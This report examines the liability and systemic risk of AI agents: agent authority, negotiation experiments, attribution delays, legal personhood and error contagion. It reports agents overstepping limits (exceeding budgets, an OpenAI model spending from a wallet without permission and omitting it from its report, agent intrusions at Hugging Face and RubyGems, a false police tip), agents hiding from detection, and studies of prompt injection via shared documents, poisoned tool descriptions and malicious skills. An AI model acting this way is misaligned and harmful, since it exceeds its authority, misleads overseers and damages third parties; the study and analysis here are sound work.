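In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a chatbot's mistake about bereavement fares. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about the fares, and it replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. Moffatt did so, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. A page linked from the chatbot's answer stated the policy correctly.

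Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that a customer had no reason to check one part against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

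The tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, so it didn't have to rule on whether the chatbot had made a binding contract. Its decisions also don't bind other courts. But its reasoning resembles apparent authority, since Air Canada had put the chatbot where customers would trust it.

*Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's highest court, concerned a contract between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it. In April 2017, after Quoine failed to update some login details, its trading program stopped posting orders, and few offers remained on the market. The platform then classed two customers who had traded with borrowed currency as having too little collateral, and automatically bought ether to close their positions. B2C2's program was selling at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the going rate. Its programmer had set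 this price for times when market data ran short. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The majority held that Quoine had no right to reverse the trades, because the platform's terms made completed trades irreversible. It also rejected the defence of mistake, which required B2C2 to have known that the other side was mistaken. Programs cannot have knowledge, and these were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the majority looked at what the programmer had known and intended. He had not written the fallback price to exploit anyone's error. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have allowed the trades to be reversed because any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have recognised a serious mistake at once.

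The majority's test is a poor fit for purchasing agents built on language models. Nobody writes their offers in advance, so the programmer will almost never have known about a particular mistake, and even absurd bargains might stand. UNCITRAL's optional article, which also covers what a party *should* have known, seems closer to Mance's approach. Its drafters considered a general rule for inferring a party's state of mind from an automated system, but left that to judges.

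### Rulings since 2024

In 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, held a medical practice liable for misleading statements its website's chatbot made about its doctors, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Like the Canadian tribunal, the court rejected the idea that the chatbot was a third party.

A Chinese court reached a different result on quite different facts. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports on a man who asked an AI platform about universities. The chatbot gave the wrong location for a campus, insisted it was right and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the offer did not express legal intent. These decisions are easy to reconcile, because Air Canada had set up its chatbot to inform customers about its fares, while the AI platform had apparently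 done nothing to suggest that its assistant could promise cash.

An agent may have full authority from its principal and still have no right to use a merchant's shop. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* describes a 2026 ruling on the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent, in which a US court distinguished a customer's permission to enter an account from the merchant's permission. Perplexity appealed.

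None of these rulings decides whether a firm must honour an order from its own purchasing agent that exceeds the agent's limit. The Legal Context Protocol is a new standard for recording the terms of agents' deals, and its *Appendix E* covers US and EU law. According to the appendix, no binding authority settles even whether an agent that buys from a website with published terms has accepted those terms for its principal.

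### Who pays for the $18,000 order

On existing principles, the firm probably has to pay for its servers. If it gave the supplier a signed grant for $20,000, it told the supplier that the agent could spend that much, and changing an internal setting doesn't take that back. The Model Law supports the same result. It treats the order as the firm's, and a firm that had approved $20,000 a few days earlier could hardly call an $18,000 order unexpected.

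The firm has a stronger case if it published the lower limit where the supplier could easily have checked it. A supplier that didn't check might struggle to show that it reasonably believed the agent had authority. A shared standard for withdrawing permission could therefore put a new burden on suppliers, who would have to use it or accept more of the risk.

If the firm has to keep the servers and can resell them for 70% of the price, it loses $5,400. If a court releases the firm after delivery, the supplier pays for the return and resale instead. Whichever side lost could try to recover from a human buyer, but it can't recover from an AI agent, so the loss stays with one of the two companies unless the firm has a claim against whoever sold it the software. Even a binding contract is of little use to the supplier if it can't find out which firm the agent acted for. Reid and colleagues expect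 that in practice the firm would rely on the marketplace's dispute process.

Speed makes the same error much more expensive. In the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, Bridget McCormack, the association's head, describes a hypothetical manufacturer. A configuration error lets its purchasing agent accept a clause requiring the manufacturer to cover third-party claims against its suppliers, even those caused by the suppliers' own conduct. The agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend, and on Monday staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. McCormack says that by the time anyone notices, the company has ratified most of the deals.

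The manufacturer could dispute that last step, because ratification normally requires the principal to know the important facts, and no person had read the clause. But doing so across hundreds of suppliers would be slow and expensive even if the manufacturer won. McCormack and the contracts scholar David Hoffman expect courts to handle such disputes with doctrines not designed for autonomous agents, with costly and unpredictable results, according to the American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* The chatbot cases are somewhat reassuring, since judges reached sensible results with ordinary rules, but none of those cases involved thousands of contracts.

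### A last check and a cooling-off period

The simplest fix is for the agent to check its authority just before it commits. In the server example, it would find the $10,000 limit and stop. This cuts the period in which the limit can be out of date from days to perhaps a second. To remove that period entirely, one system has to check the limit and reserve the money in a single step, as a bank does when it approves a card payment.

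The supplier can also ask for proof. A new protocol, x401, lets an online service request evidence of who authorised an agent's actions, according to Biometric Update. If the firm requires a person to approve large orders, it also needs to know that a person did so. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the biometrics company iProov, points out that an agent holding someone's password or passkey can supply the approval itself. iProov's software checks for a live face instead.

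A last check wouldn't have helped if the firm had discovered its mistake an hour after the deal. Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period in which either principal can intervene before the transaction clears. They also suggest that both agents first issue structured statements of the terms that people and monitoring software can compare.

A free right to cancel costs the supplier money, however. Suppose the supplier must hold an $18,000 order for a day, and the market price is equally likely to move to $18,500 or $17,500. If the price rises, the firm keeps the order and the supplier gives up $500. If the price falls, the firm cancels and buys elsewhere for $17,500. On average, the right to cancel is worth $250 to the firm, at the supplier's expense. Suppliers would raise prices or charge a cancellation fee, and the delay would offset some of the speed that made agents attractive.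 A right to cancel therefore makes more sense for large or unusual orders than for boxes of cables.

### Agents that read the same terms differently

Two agents can exceed what their principals intended without breaking any limit, because they interpret the same words differently. Suppose the server contract has a field labelled "delivered by 14 December". The supplier's agent enters the date the goods leave the warehouse, while the purchasing agent reads it as the date they reach the data centre. Both systems record a successful deal, and nobody notices the mismatch until the servers are late.

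A common message format doesn't prevent this. It can require both agents to enter a date under "delivered", but it can't ensure that they mean the same thing by it. An attacker could exploit any difference in meaning. Reid and colleagues recommend that participants agree in advance on definitions of terms such as "delivery" and "authorise payment". They also recommend naming an authority whose interpretation is final, since each principal can otherwise sincerely insist that its own agent acted correctly.

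An English court faced this problem in *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864). Two merchants had agreed on a sale of cotton to arrive on the ship *Peerless* from Bombay. Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay, one in October and the other in December, and each merchant had a different one in mind. The buyer didn't have to take the cotton. If a court found both readings of "delivered" equally reasonable, the firm and the supplier might have no contract at all, even though both agents had valid authority and signed identical data. More often, a court would pick the meaning usual in the trade.

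### Experiments on agents that negotiate with each other

Evidence on how often agents break their limits comes mostly from simulations. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models bargain over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The buying agent knew the retail price and its budget, while the selling agent also knew the wholesale cost. Budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, so in some negotiations the right decision was to walk away. The researchers instructed agents to reject any deal outside their limits.

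| Model | Deals over the buyer's budget | Deals below the seller's cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator overall but exceeded its budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini, so bargaining skill didn't guarantee that a model would follow its instructions. These models are old now, and newer ones may follow instructions better. No model overspent when its budget covered the retail price. Cutting a purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation puts it in the more dangerous position, where its budget no longer covers what it was sent to buy. The agent might exceed the new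 limit even after reading it, so the firm should have an ordinary program outside the agent block any order over the limit.

An agent that stays within its limit can still lose money to a stronger opponent. Zhu and colleagues compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 with deals between DeepSeek-R1 and weaker models. The weaker models paid 1% to 2% more as buyers and received 7% to 14% less as sellers. On an $18,000 order, that would be up to about $380 for the buyer and $2,500 for the seller. The average deal was worth about $1.4 million, so house sales dominate the totals and the percentages may not apply to server hardware.

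Some buying agents with generous budgets paid more than the listed price. Typically the seller asked early how much the buyer could spend, the agent answered, and the seller quoted a price near that figure. The average discount was also nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budgets than at the lowest.

A supplier that can read the purchasing agent's grant and see the $20,000 limit is less likely to accept an unauthorised order, but it also learns how much it can ask for. The agent could show the grant only after the two sides have agreed on a price. Or it could prove cryptographically that the price is within the limit without revealing the limit, much as Reid and colleagues suggest that an agent could certify "sufficient funds" without disclosing an account balance.

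Principals may also make their agents too tough. Hadfield and Koh observe that negotiators have long gained an advantage by sending a delegate who is less eager to settle, and that AI agents make it easy to set how stubborn the delegate is. Suppose the servers cost the supplier $14,000 and are worth $20,000 to the firm. If the firm's agent refuses to pay more than $15,000 and the supplier's agent refuses to take less than $19,000, they make no deal, and the two companies forgo a combined gain of $6,000.

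Reid and colleagues note that Walmart already uses AI agents from the software company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set bounds, but the suppliers still use human negotiators.

### The Legal Context Protocol

In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association and the blockchain company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for recording which terms governed an agent's deal. In ordinary trade, messages, drafts and signed copies provide that record. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* warns that when agents make millions of deals a day, the record may be partial, inconsistent or missing.

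A seller using the protocol puts a small file at a fixed address on its website. The file links to the terms and can include their digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. The buying agent downloads the terms, checks them against the fingerprint, and goes ahead if they are acceptable. The fingerprint is stored in the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, anyone can recompute the fingerprint from either copy and see whether it matches the one in the record.

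Legal Context Protocol has four levels, and the parties choose one according to what is at stake:

- **Informational:** the agent can find the terms, and buying implies consent.
- **Provable:** the fingerprint shows exactly what the terms were.
- **Signed:** the buyer's key signs the terms, which is evidence of explicit consent.
- **Integrated:** the record also connects to services such as dispute resolution and escrow.

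The protocol would stop a supplier from quietly changing its warranty after a sale. It would also help with the late servers if the terms defined "delivered", but two agents with identical documents can still read an undefined word differently.

It would do little about the outdated spending limit. McCormack says that it doesn't solve problems of agent authority, and the Association says that it makes an agreement provable, not enforceable. At the signed level, the buyer's own policy sets what its agent may sign. An agent working from an old copy of that policy could produce a valid signature on an $18,000 order after the firm had cut the limit to $10,000. The record would then mostly help the supplier, which could prove the terms and the signature. The firm would still have to prove that it had lowered the limit before the sale and that the supplier had reason to know.

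## Harm that cannot be traced to a responsible party

In a dispute over an $18,000 order, the supplier at least knows which firm to sue. But agents can also harm companies that never made a deal with them. Suppose an unfamiliar agent uses the supplier's public order form to reserve server after server and never pays. The supplier has nothing left to sell in its busiest week and loses $100,000. Before it can claim that money, it has to find out who ran the agent.

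### From the action to someone who can pay

The supplier has to connect the reservations to a particular agent, the agent to its *operator* (whoever runs it), and the operator to a *legal person*, meaning a human or an organisation that a court can order to pay. The operator is often also the principal, but when a consumer uses an AI company's shopping assistant, the consumer is the principal and the company is the operator.

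When agents share an account, the log doesn't show which one acted. Companies also have many accounts and keys that belong to software, known as non-human identities, to keep track of. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million of them, which found 144 for every human identity. Sharing an account often hurts the operator more than the victim. A supplier harmed by an agent can pursue the company that owns the account without knowing which agent misbehaved, but the company can't tell which agent to repair. A public order form is worse for the supplier because it doesn't require an account.

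Self-hosting can break the second link. If the reserving agent runs on a commercial model, the model's developer has a customer account and usually some record of the requests. An operator can instead download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may copy, and run it on its own machine. Then only the operator has those records, and it can delete them. The supplier might see the internet address of a rented server, but the hosting company may be abroad or may have accepted a false name. Operators also have legitimate reasons to self-host. For example, Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own servers to investigate the July intrusion, partly to keep sensitive data in-house.

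An abandoned agent can cause losses that its owner cannot cover, even if the owner is identified. Suppose a start-up pays for a year of hosting and closes after four months, but nobody switches off its agent. The agent can go on reserving servers for the next eight months. The supplier might trace it to the start-up, only to find a dissolved company with no money.

Sub-agents lengthen the chain that a victim has to trace. A reseller's agent might hire a sourcing agent, which uses another company's agent to make the reservations, and each company may know only those it deals with directly. If a victim can trace each link 80% of the time, independently of the others, it can trace three links 51% of the time and five links 33%. But a victim often doesn't need the whole chain, because it can sue the company whose agent did the damage. That company can then try to recover the money from whoever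 hired it, as subcontractors do. Long chains do the most harm when the operator of the agent that did the damage is unknown or can't pay.

Sometimes no single party is responsible for a harm. If 200 firms' purchasing agents each notice that stock is falling and reserve two extra servers, together they take 400 servers off the market, although each reservation is sensible. Reid and colleagues warn of failures like this, which arise between agents and fall outside any single organisation's controls. Even perfect records of who reserved what would not show who was to blame.

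Even an identified operator may not be liable. Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate. Judges can still hold companies responsible under ordinary rules, as the Canadian and German chatbot cases show, but in many legal systems the supplier would also have to prove that the operator was careless.

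### How weak attribution weakens deterrence

Liability compensates victims and gives operators a reason to prevent harm. Suppose a bug has a 2% chance each year of making the reserving agent cause the $100,000 loss, and a $500 program that caps the number of open reservations would remove the risk. The expected harm is $2,000 a year, so the program is worth buying. An operator that always had to pay for the damage would buy it out of self-interest.

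If victims trace only one such harm in five, the operator's expected liability falls to $400. A self-interested operator would then skip the program to save $100. The supplier's expected loss is still $2,000, so the two companies together are $1,500 a year worse off on average.

The same thing happens if victims always trace the harm but the operator has only $20,000. It can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is 2% of $20,000, again $400. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause tend to take too little care and have less reason to buy liability insurance.

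In general, let *c* be the cost of a precaution that removes a risk, *p* the chance of harm without it, *L* the size of the harm, *q* the chance that the operator has to answer for it, and *A* the operator's assets. A self-interested operator that doesn't mind risk takes the precaution only if

*c* ≤ *q* × *p* × min(*L*, *A*).

With the figures above, a wealthy operator buys the program if victims can trace at least 25% of harms to it, and an operator whose harms are always traced buys the program if it has at least $25,000. Limited assets and incomplete tracing also compound. An operator with $40,000 whose harms are traced half the time has an expected liability of $400, so it skips the program, though it would buy if it had only one of these problems.

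Courts could make up for weak tracing by raising damages. If victims trace one harm in five, awarding five times the loss restores the expected liability to $2,000 for an operator that can pay $500,000. Higher damages have no effect on an operator with only $20,000, which could not pay even the original loss. Judges would also have to know what share of harms goes untraced, which is hard to estimate.

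Operators can also make themselves harder to trace. Suppose an operator can rent an anonymous server for an extra $50, which cuts its chance of being found from 100% to 20%. Hiding and skipping the program then costs it $450 on average, while an honest operator that runs the program spends $500. Careful operators are therefore at a disadvantage where hiding is cheap.

Small losses may go untraced even when tracing is possible. If an investigation costs $5,000, a victim who lost $300 won't pay for one. A thousand such victims together lose $300,000, and the agent's operator may never hear about the losses. Credentials that made tracing almost free would help these victims most.

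The calculation leaves out other reasons to be careful, such as reputation, contracts and decency. It also fits small operators better than large ones. A company with ten agents that carry the same risk would buy a $500 program that protects all of them, because the program removes $4,000 of expected liability even when victims trace only one harm in five. Weak attribution therefore encourages carelessness most among small, poor or anonymous operators.

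### How long tracing took in 2026

Several incidents at AI developers give some idea of how slow attribution can be, even when the responsible company is large and well known.

| Incident | When it happened | When someone linked it to the developer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's false police tip in Philadelphia | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days, and 81 before the police knew |
| OpenAI model's spending of test cryptocurrency | 26 June | 25 September | 91 days |
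| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | 20 July | 11 days from the start |
| Disruption of RubyGems | From 11 May | September | About four months |

Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder through a police website. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The tip read as if it came from a witness who had seen someone matching the description. It was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

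The police had the tip in their records all along but didn't know an AI model had written it. Anthropic told them on 7 October, nine days after discovering it, and they called the overall delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). If the model's request had carried its operator's signature, the police could have identified Anthropic on the first day, provided someone had checked the spam.

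The cryptocurrency case shows why an agent's own report is a poor record of its actions. OpenAI had asked an internal research model to update a trading app and run it on a test network. The model paid the network's fees from a wallet it had no permission to use, then left the spending out of its final report, as Grigera Naón (2026) describes in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*. The tokens had little real-world value. OpenAI's internal logs contained the evidence from the start, but the company found it only three months later, during an audit of earlier runs.

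Hugging Face noticed an intrusion quickly but couldn't identify the intruder. The attack ended on 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Three days later, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous agent system had carried it out. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and reconstructed the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events, but it still didn't know which model the system used.

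OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day about the attack, unaware that its own agents were responsible. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that on 20 July OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI made this public the next day. Hugging Face's detailed logs were not enough to identify the responsible party until they were compared with OpenAI's records.

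RubyGems, a public library of software packages, had to suspend new sign-ups for several days in May after agents flooded it with packages. The non-profit Nightingale Collective traced the agents to OpenAI four months later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and the agents had accessed 49 of the same files as agents in another OpenAI incident. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own. The "oai" label alone would have been weak evidence, since anyone can put a company's initials in a package name, including a malicious operator trying to shift the blame.

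Harm that cannot be traced adds to systemic risk because its cause has more time to do damage and the victims' defences affect other people. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI's staff learned of their agents' role at RubyGems only from the Nightingale Collective. The independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller linked suspicious activity at Hugging Face on 13 May to OpenAI's agents and told Reuters that catching it then could have prevented the July intrusion. Nobody can prove that, but OpenAI has said that in hindsight some early signals should have prompted a faster response. The RubyGems suspension locked out new users who had nothing to do with the agents.

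Each of these agents had an identifiable developer with records to search. In Philadelphia and in the cryptocurrency case, the developer seems to have been the only party able to notice. If an anonymous operator's agent had sent the false tip, the police would probably still have it filed as spam. The incidents therefore show that tracing takes weeks or months under fairly good conditions, but not what share of harms goes untraced.

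Victims also depended on developers being willing to look for incidents and disclose them. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found incidents dating back to April. OpenAI now publishes a list of such incidents, which had 19 entries by mid-October. The company has said the industry lacks clear standards for disclosing them, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*.

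Without such standards, an operator that causes harm can save money by staying silent. If an operator has caused $100,000 of harm and the victim has a one-in-five chance of identifying it without help, confessing costs the operator $100,000 and silence costs $20,000 on average. A fine for concealment would have to exceed $400,000 to make confessing cheaper. Publicity also brings other costs, such as lawsuits. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

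### Agents with no owner

People sometimes call an agent ownerless when someone is responsible for it. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to describing the Hugging Face attack as the work of an AI acting on its own, because this shifts some of the blame away from OpenAI, and people had decided to switch off specific safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University called the attack "almost entirely self-directed", according to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026). They can both be right, because OpenAI ran the models and chose the test conditions, whatever the agents then did by themselves.

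The former operator of an abandoned agent, or the hidden operator of an anonymous one, may still owe compensation if the victim can find them. Hadfield and colleagues also raise the possibility of AI systems that have no human principal and run themselves on poorly monitored infrastructure to avoid detection. Liability can't deter an agent like that, because no one would have to pay compensation for the harm it does.

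An agent that cannot be traced to a responsible party would still need a computer to run on. If its server costs $200 a month and it has $2,000 in cryptocurrency, it can run for ten months, and it can run indefinitely if it earns $200 a month. The hosting company is then best placed to stop it, and may be the only party that can. Lawmakers could make hosting companies liable for ignoring credible warnings, but hosts might then shut down legitimate customers after false complaints. A registry linking agents to their principals would help hosts decide which complaints to believe.

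### Legal personhood for agents

Some lawmakers want to give agents their own legal form. The Argentine government's bill would create an "automated company", which does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operations. Such a company would have to declare this in its articles and include the word "Automatizada" in its name, according to Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores* (in Spanish). The bill was still in committee in late September 2026. In July, Delaware introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", which Hadfield and colleagues describe as similar.

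Argentina's proposal for AI-run companies is less radical than President Javier Milei's talk of "non-human corporations" suggests. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* cites corporate lawyers who say each company would need a human administrator to oversee it. The company, not the AI agent, would be the legal person and would be liable for damage the agent causes. Administrators who let AI make decisions would still have to supervise the results.

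The best argument for personhood is that it gives victims and counterparties a definite party to sue. Hadfield and colleagues note that businesses might refuse to deal with an agent-run company if they couldn't sue it for breach of contract. A legal person can also own property and owe taxes. If the abandoned agent that reserved the servers had belonged to a company with $20,000 still in its account, the supplier could have recovered a fifth of its loss.

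Hadfield and colleagues doubt that personhood is necessary, because tort law, property law and ordinary companies can already make people answer for what their agents do. They also warn that owners could escape liability by shifting it onto an agent. Suppose a business with $1 million runs the reserving agent itself. It expects to pay $2,000 a year for the harm, so it buys the $500 program. If it moves the agent into an automated company with $20,000 of capital, it can lose only that capital. Its expected liability falls to $400, so it skips the program.

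Owners can already shield their personal assets from liability with an ordinary limited company, but the new legal form could strengthen that shield if courts found it harder to hold the owners personally responsible. Under the Argentine bill, victims could reach the owners' personal assets if the harm was intentional, according to Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (in Spanish). The lawyer Pablo Serdán told Pessarini that intent or fault would be hard to establish when algorithms without a will of their own made the decisions, even with a named person in charge.

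Much depends on which safeguards lawmakers add. Pessarini reports that the academic proposal behind the bill included insurance, an off switch, oversight bodies and a committee of people who would share liability. According to the AI specialist Maximiliano Firtman, the bill doesn't specify these safeguards. In the example, a minimum capital of $25,000 would be just enough to restore the company's incentive to buy the program. Compulsory insurance for the full $100,000 would work better, provided the insurer could check whether the company had it. The insurer would then charge about $2,000 a year without the program and very little with it, so buying the program would save the company money. An insurer that couldn't check would charge the same either way, so the company would have no reason to buy the program.

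Personhood would do little about harm from unknown agents, because an operator that wants to stay hidden won't register a company. Argentina's bill would also recognise decentralised organisations whose members vote with digital tokens, but it would require them to identify and register the token users. Ricardo Mihura Estrada, a former president of Bitcoin Argentina, expects an industry built around anonymity to find that difficult. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, suggested that the bill should specify a digital ID for agents to use when dealing with people and companies. The supplier could then check which automated company, if any, an agent belonged to before letting it reserve anything.

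## Errors that spread between organisations

Suppose a supplier's sales agent misreads a data sheet and lists a server with 64 GB of memory as having 640 GB. A firm's purchasing agent relies on the listing and orders the server. A reseller's agent copies the listing into its own catalogue, a price-comparison service copies it from the reseller, and by the next day companies that have never heard of the supplier are ordering the wrong machine. Every agent in this chain is honest and acts for a company that anyone could identify.

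Reid and colleagues describe several ways for a fault to reach agents whose owners have no dealings with one another. Four matter most:

- Many agents use the same tool, software library or registry, and the fault is in that.
- One agent accepts another's output without checking it and passes it on.
- Many agents run on the same model and make the same mistake without exchanging a message.
- Agents respond to a shared signal, such as a price or a reputation score, and their responses move it.

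### When a fault dies out and when it grows

The simplest model of spread comes from the study of epidemics. Suppose each affected agent deals with n others and passes the fault to each with probability p. On average it affects n × p others, each of those affects n × p more, and so on. If n × p is below 1, every round is smaller than the one before, and the expected total, counting the first agent, is

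1 + np + (np)² + (np)³ + … = 1/(1 − np).

Suppose each faulty agent deals with n other agents and passes the fault to each with probability p. If n = 20 and p = 4%, each faulty agent passes the fault to 0.8 others on average, and the fault affects an average of five agents, including the first. If p is 6%, each passes it to 1.2 others on average, and the expected number of affected agents grows without limit in this model.

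Even then, growth isn't certain, because the first few agents may happen to pass the fault to nobody. The probability q that the fault dies out satisfies q = (1 − p + pq)ⁿ, which gives about 67% for p = 6%, so about one fault in three keeps spreading. A firm that has seen a few small faults disappear has therefore learned little about whether a large one is possible.

When a fault keeps spreading at n × p = 1.2, the number of newly affected agents doubles about every four hand-offs. Each doubling would take four days among people who pass work on once a day, but four minutes among agents that do it once a minute.

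The model leaves out clustering and repair, both of which slow the spread. It treats each of the 20 contacts as new, but a firm's suppliers and freight companies also deal with one another, so some contacts already have the fault. Repair reduces the number of contacts an agent makes while it is faulty.

The calculation also assumes that agents are evenly connected, and uneven connections can make a fault spread much more. Suppose one agent in ten deals with 110 others and the rest deal with ten each. The average is still 20, but a fault that follows links reaches well-connected agents more often, and the agent at the end of a randomly chosen link has 65 contacts on average. If the chance of passing the fault to each contact is p = 4%, each newly affected agent affects about 2.6 more, so a fault that died out in the even network now grows.

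*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) accordingly ties the threshold to the structure of the network, not just an average. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) gives a general form for false claims. If H is a list of how wrong each agent is in one round, the next round is

H′ = PH + ε,

where each entry of the matrix P measures how much one agent's error adds to another's, and ε holds the new errors that agents make by themselves. Errors amplify if the largest eigenvalue of P is above 1. For agents with 20 contacts each and a 4% chance per contact, that eigenvalue is 0.8, the same as n × p.

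The ε term means that errors can spread without an attacker and that a network below the threshold can still be harmful. If agents keep making new errors at a steady rate, a network with an eigenvalue of 0.8 settles at five times as many errors as the agents would make separately.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) proposes testing how each agent responds to an error in its input, then combining the results to predict how far errors spread through the system. Its predictions captured the relative strength of spread across several models and workflows. A firm could run these tests on its own agents but not on an unfamiliar organisation's.

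### An outbreak among personal assistants

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closest to testing the simple model. It simulated workplaces and households in which each person had an AI assistant. The assistants couldn't message one another or see one another's memories, and were linked only by documents their users exchanged. At the start, a few documents contained planted instructions that an assistant might remember and copy into its later work.

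Each of the three largest simulations had 30 people and three planted documents. Thirty-six smaller ones measured how often a chain of transmission continued after each step.

| Model running every assistant | Share of 30 assistants affected | Chance that a chain continued at each step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 98% |

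Assistants affected early on passed the instructions to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, which is above the threshold. But the outbreak grew steadily, by roughly one assistant every two time steps, because an assistant could pick up the instructions only when its user asked it to read an affected document. Connections were very uneven, and about 53% of affected assistants passed the instructions to nobody, while the top 20% caused 69% of the spread.

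Repair was also harder than the simple model suggests. One document kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 cases in its run. Clearing an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak like this, because the next affected document it reads can bring the error back.

These percentages are probably near the high end of what would happen outside a simulation. The researchers tuned the attack to each model, every assistant in a run used the same model, and the assistants could reach an outside service that the attacker ran, though firms can block unapproved services. The attack was also more expensive against better models. The search for a version that worked against GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 jobs, and the researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost.

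### Poisoned tools and skills

A fault in a shared tool can reach every user of the tool in one step, without travelling from agent to agent, so staying below the threshold for spread between agents doesn't protect them.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, tested agents connected to tools whose descriptions contained malicious instructions. They added these poisoned tools to the real ones from 45 live servers and gave agents ordinary requests in 1,348 test cases. An attack succeeded if the agent used a legitimate tool to do something harmful, such as exposing private data. Attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average across 20 model settings, and in 72.8% for the most vulnerable, OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model refused less than 3% of the time. More capable models were often easier to exploit because they followed instructions better. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier,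 so these rates may not hold for current ones.

Skills are packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a task, such as editing presentations. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 1,070 malicious skills, made for the study, on coding agents built from four frameworks and five models. Between 11.6% and 33.5% of the skills got the agent to take a harmful action, depending on the combination of framework and model. Automatic scanning caught 90.7% of the skills, but 2.5% got past both the scanner and the model's own safeguards. Vendors confirmed four security flaws and fixed two.

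These tests began with the poisoned tool or skill already loaded, so they don't show how many agents would pick one up. There is some evidence that many could. Qu and colleagues mention one marketplace that listed more than 631,000 skills with no mandatory security review. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm AIR built a harmless fake skill that got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, according to AIR, reached 26,000 agents. If a malicious skill reached as many agents and worked at the lowest rate Qu and colleagues found, it would compromise about 3,000 of them.

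Criminals already use shared software to attack many organisations at once. *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (2026) describes ClawHavoc, a campaign in which attackers filled the marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, with skills that stole cloud credentials. In May 2026, self-spreading malware compromised more than 170 software packages with over 518 million combined downloads, and stole some credentials from two OpenAI employees' devices, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*.

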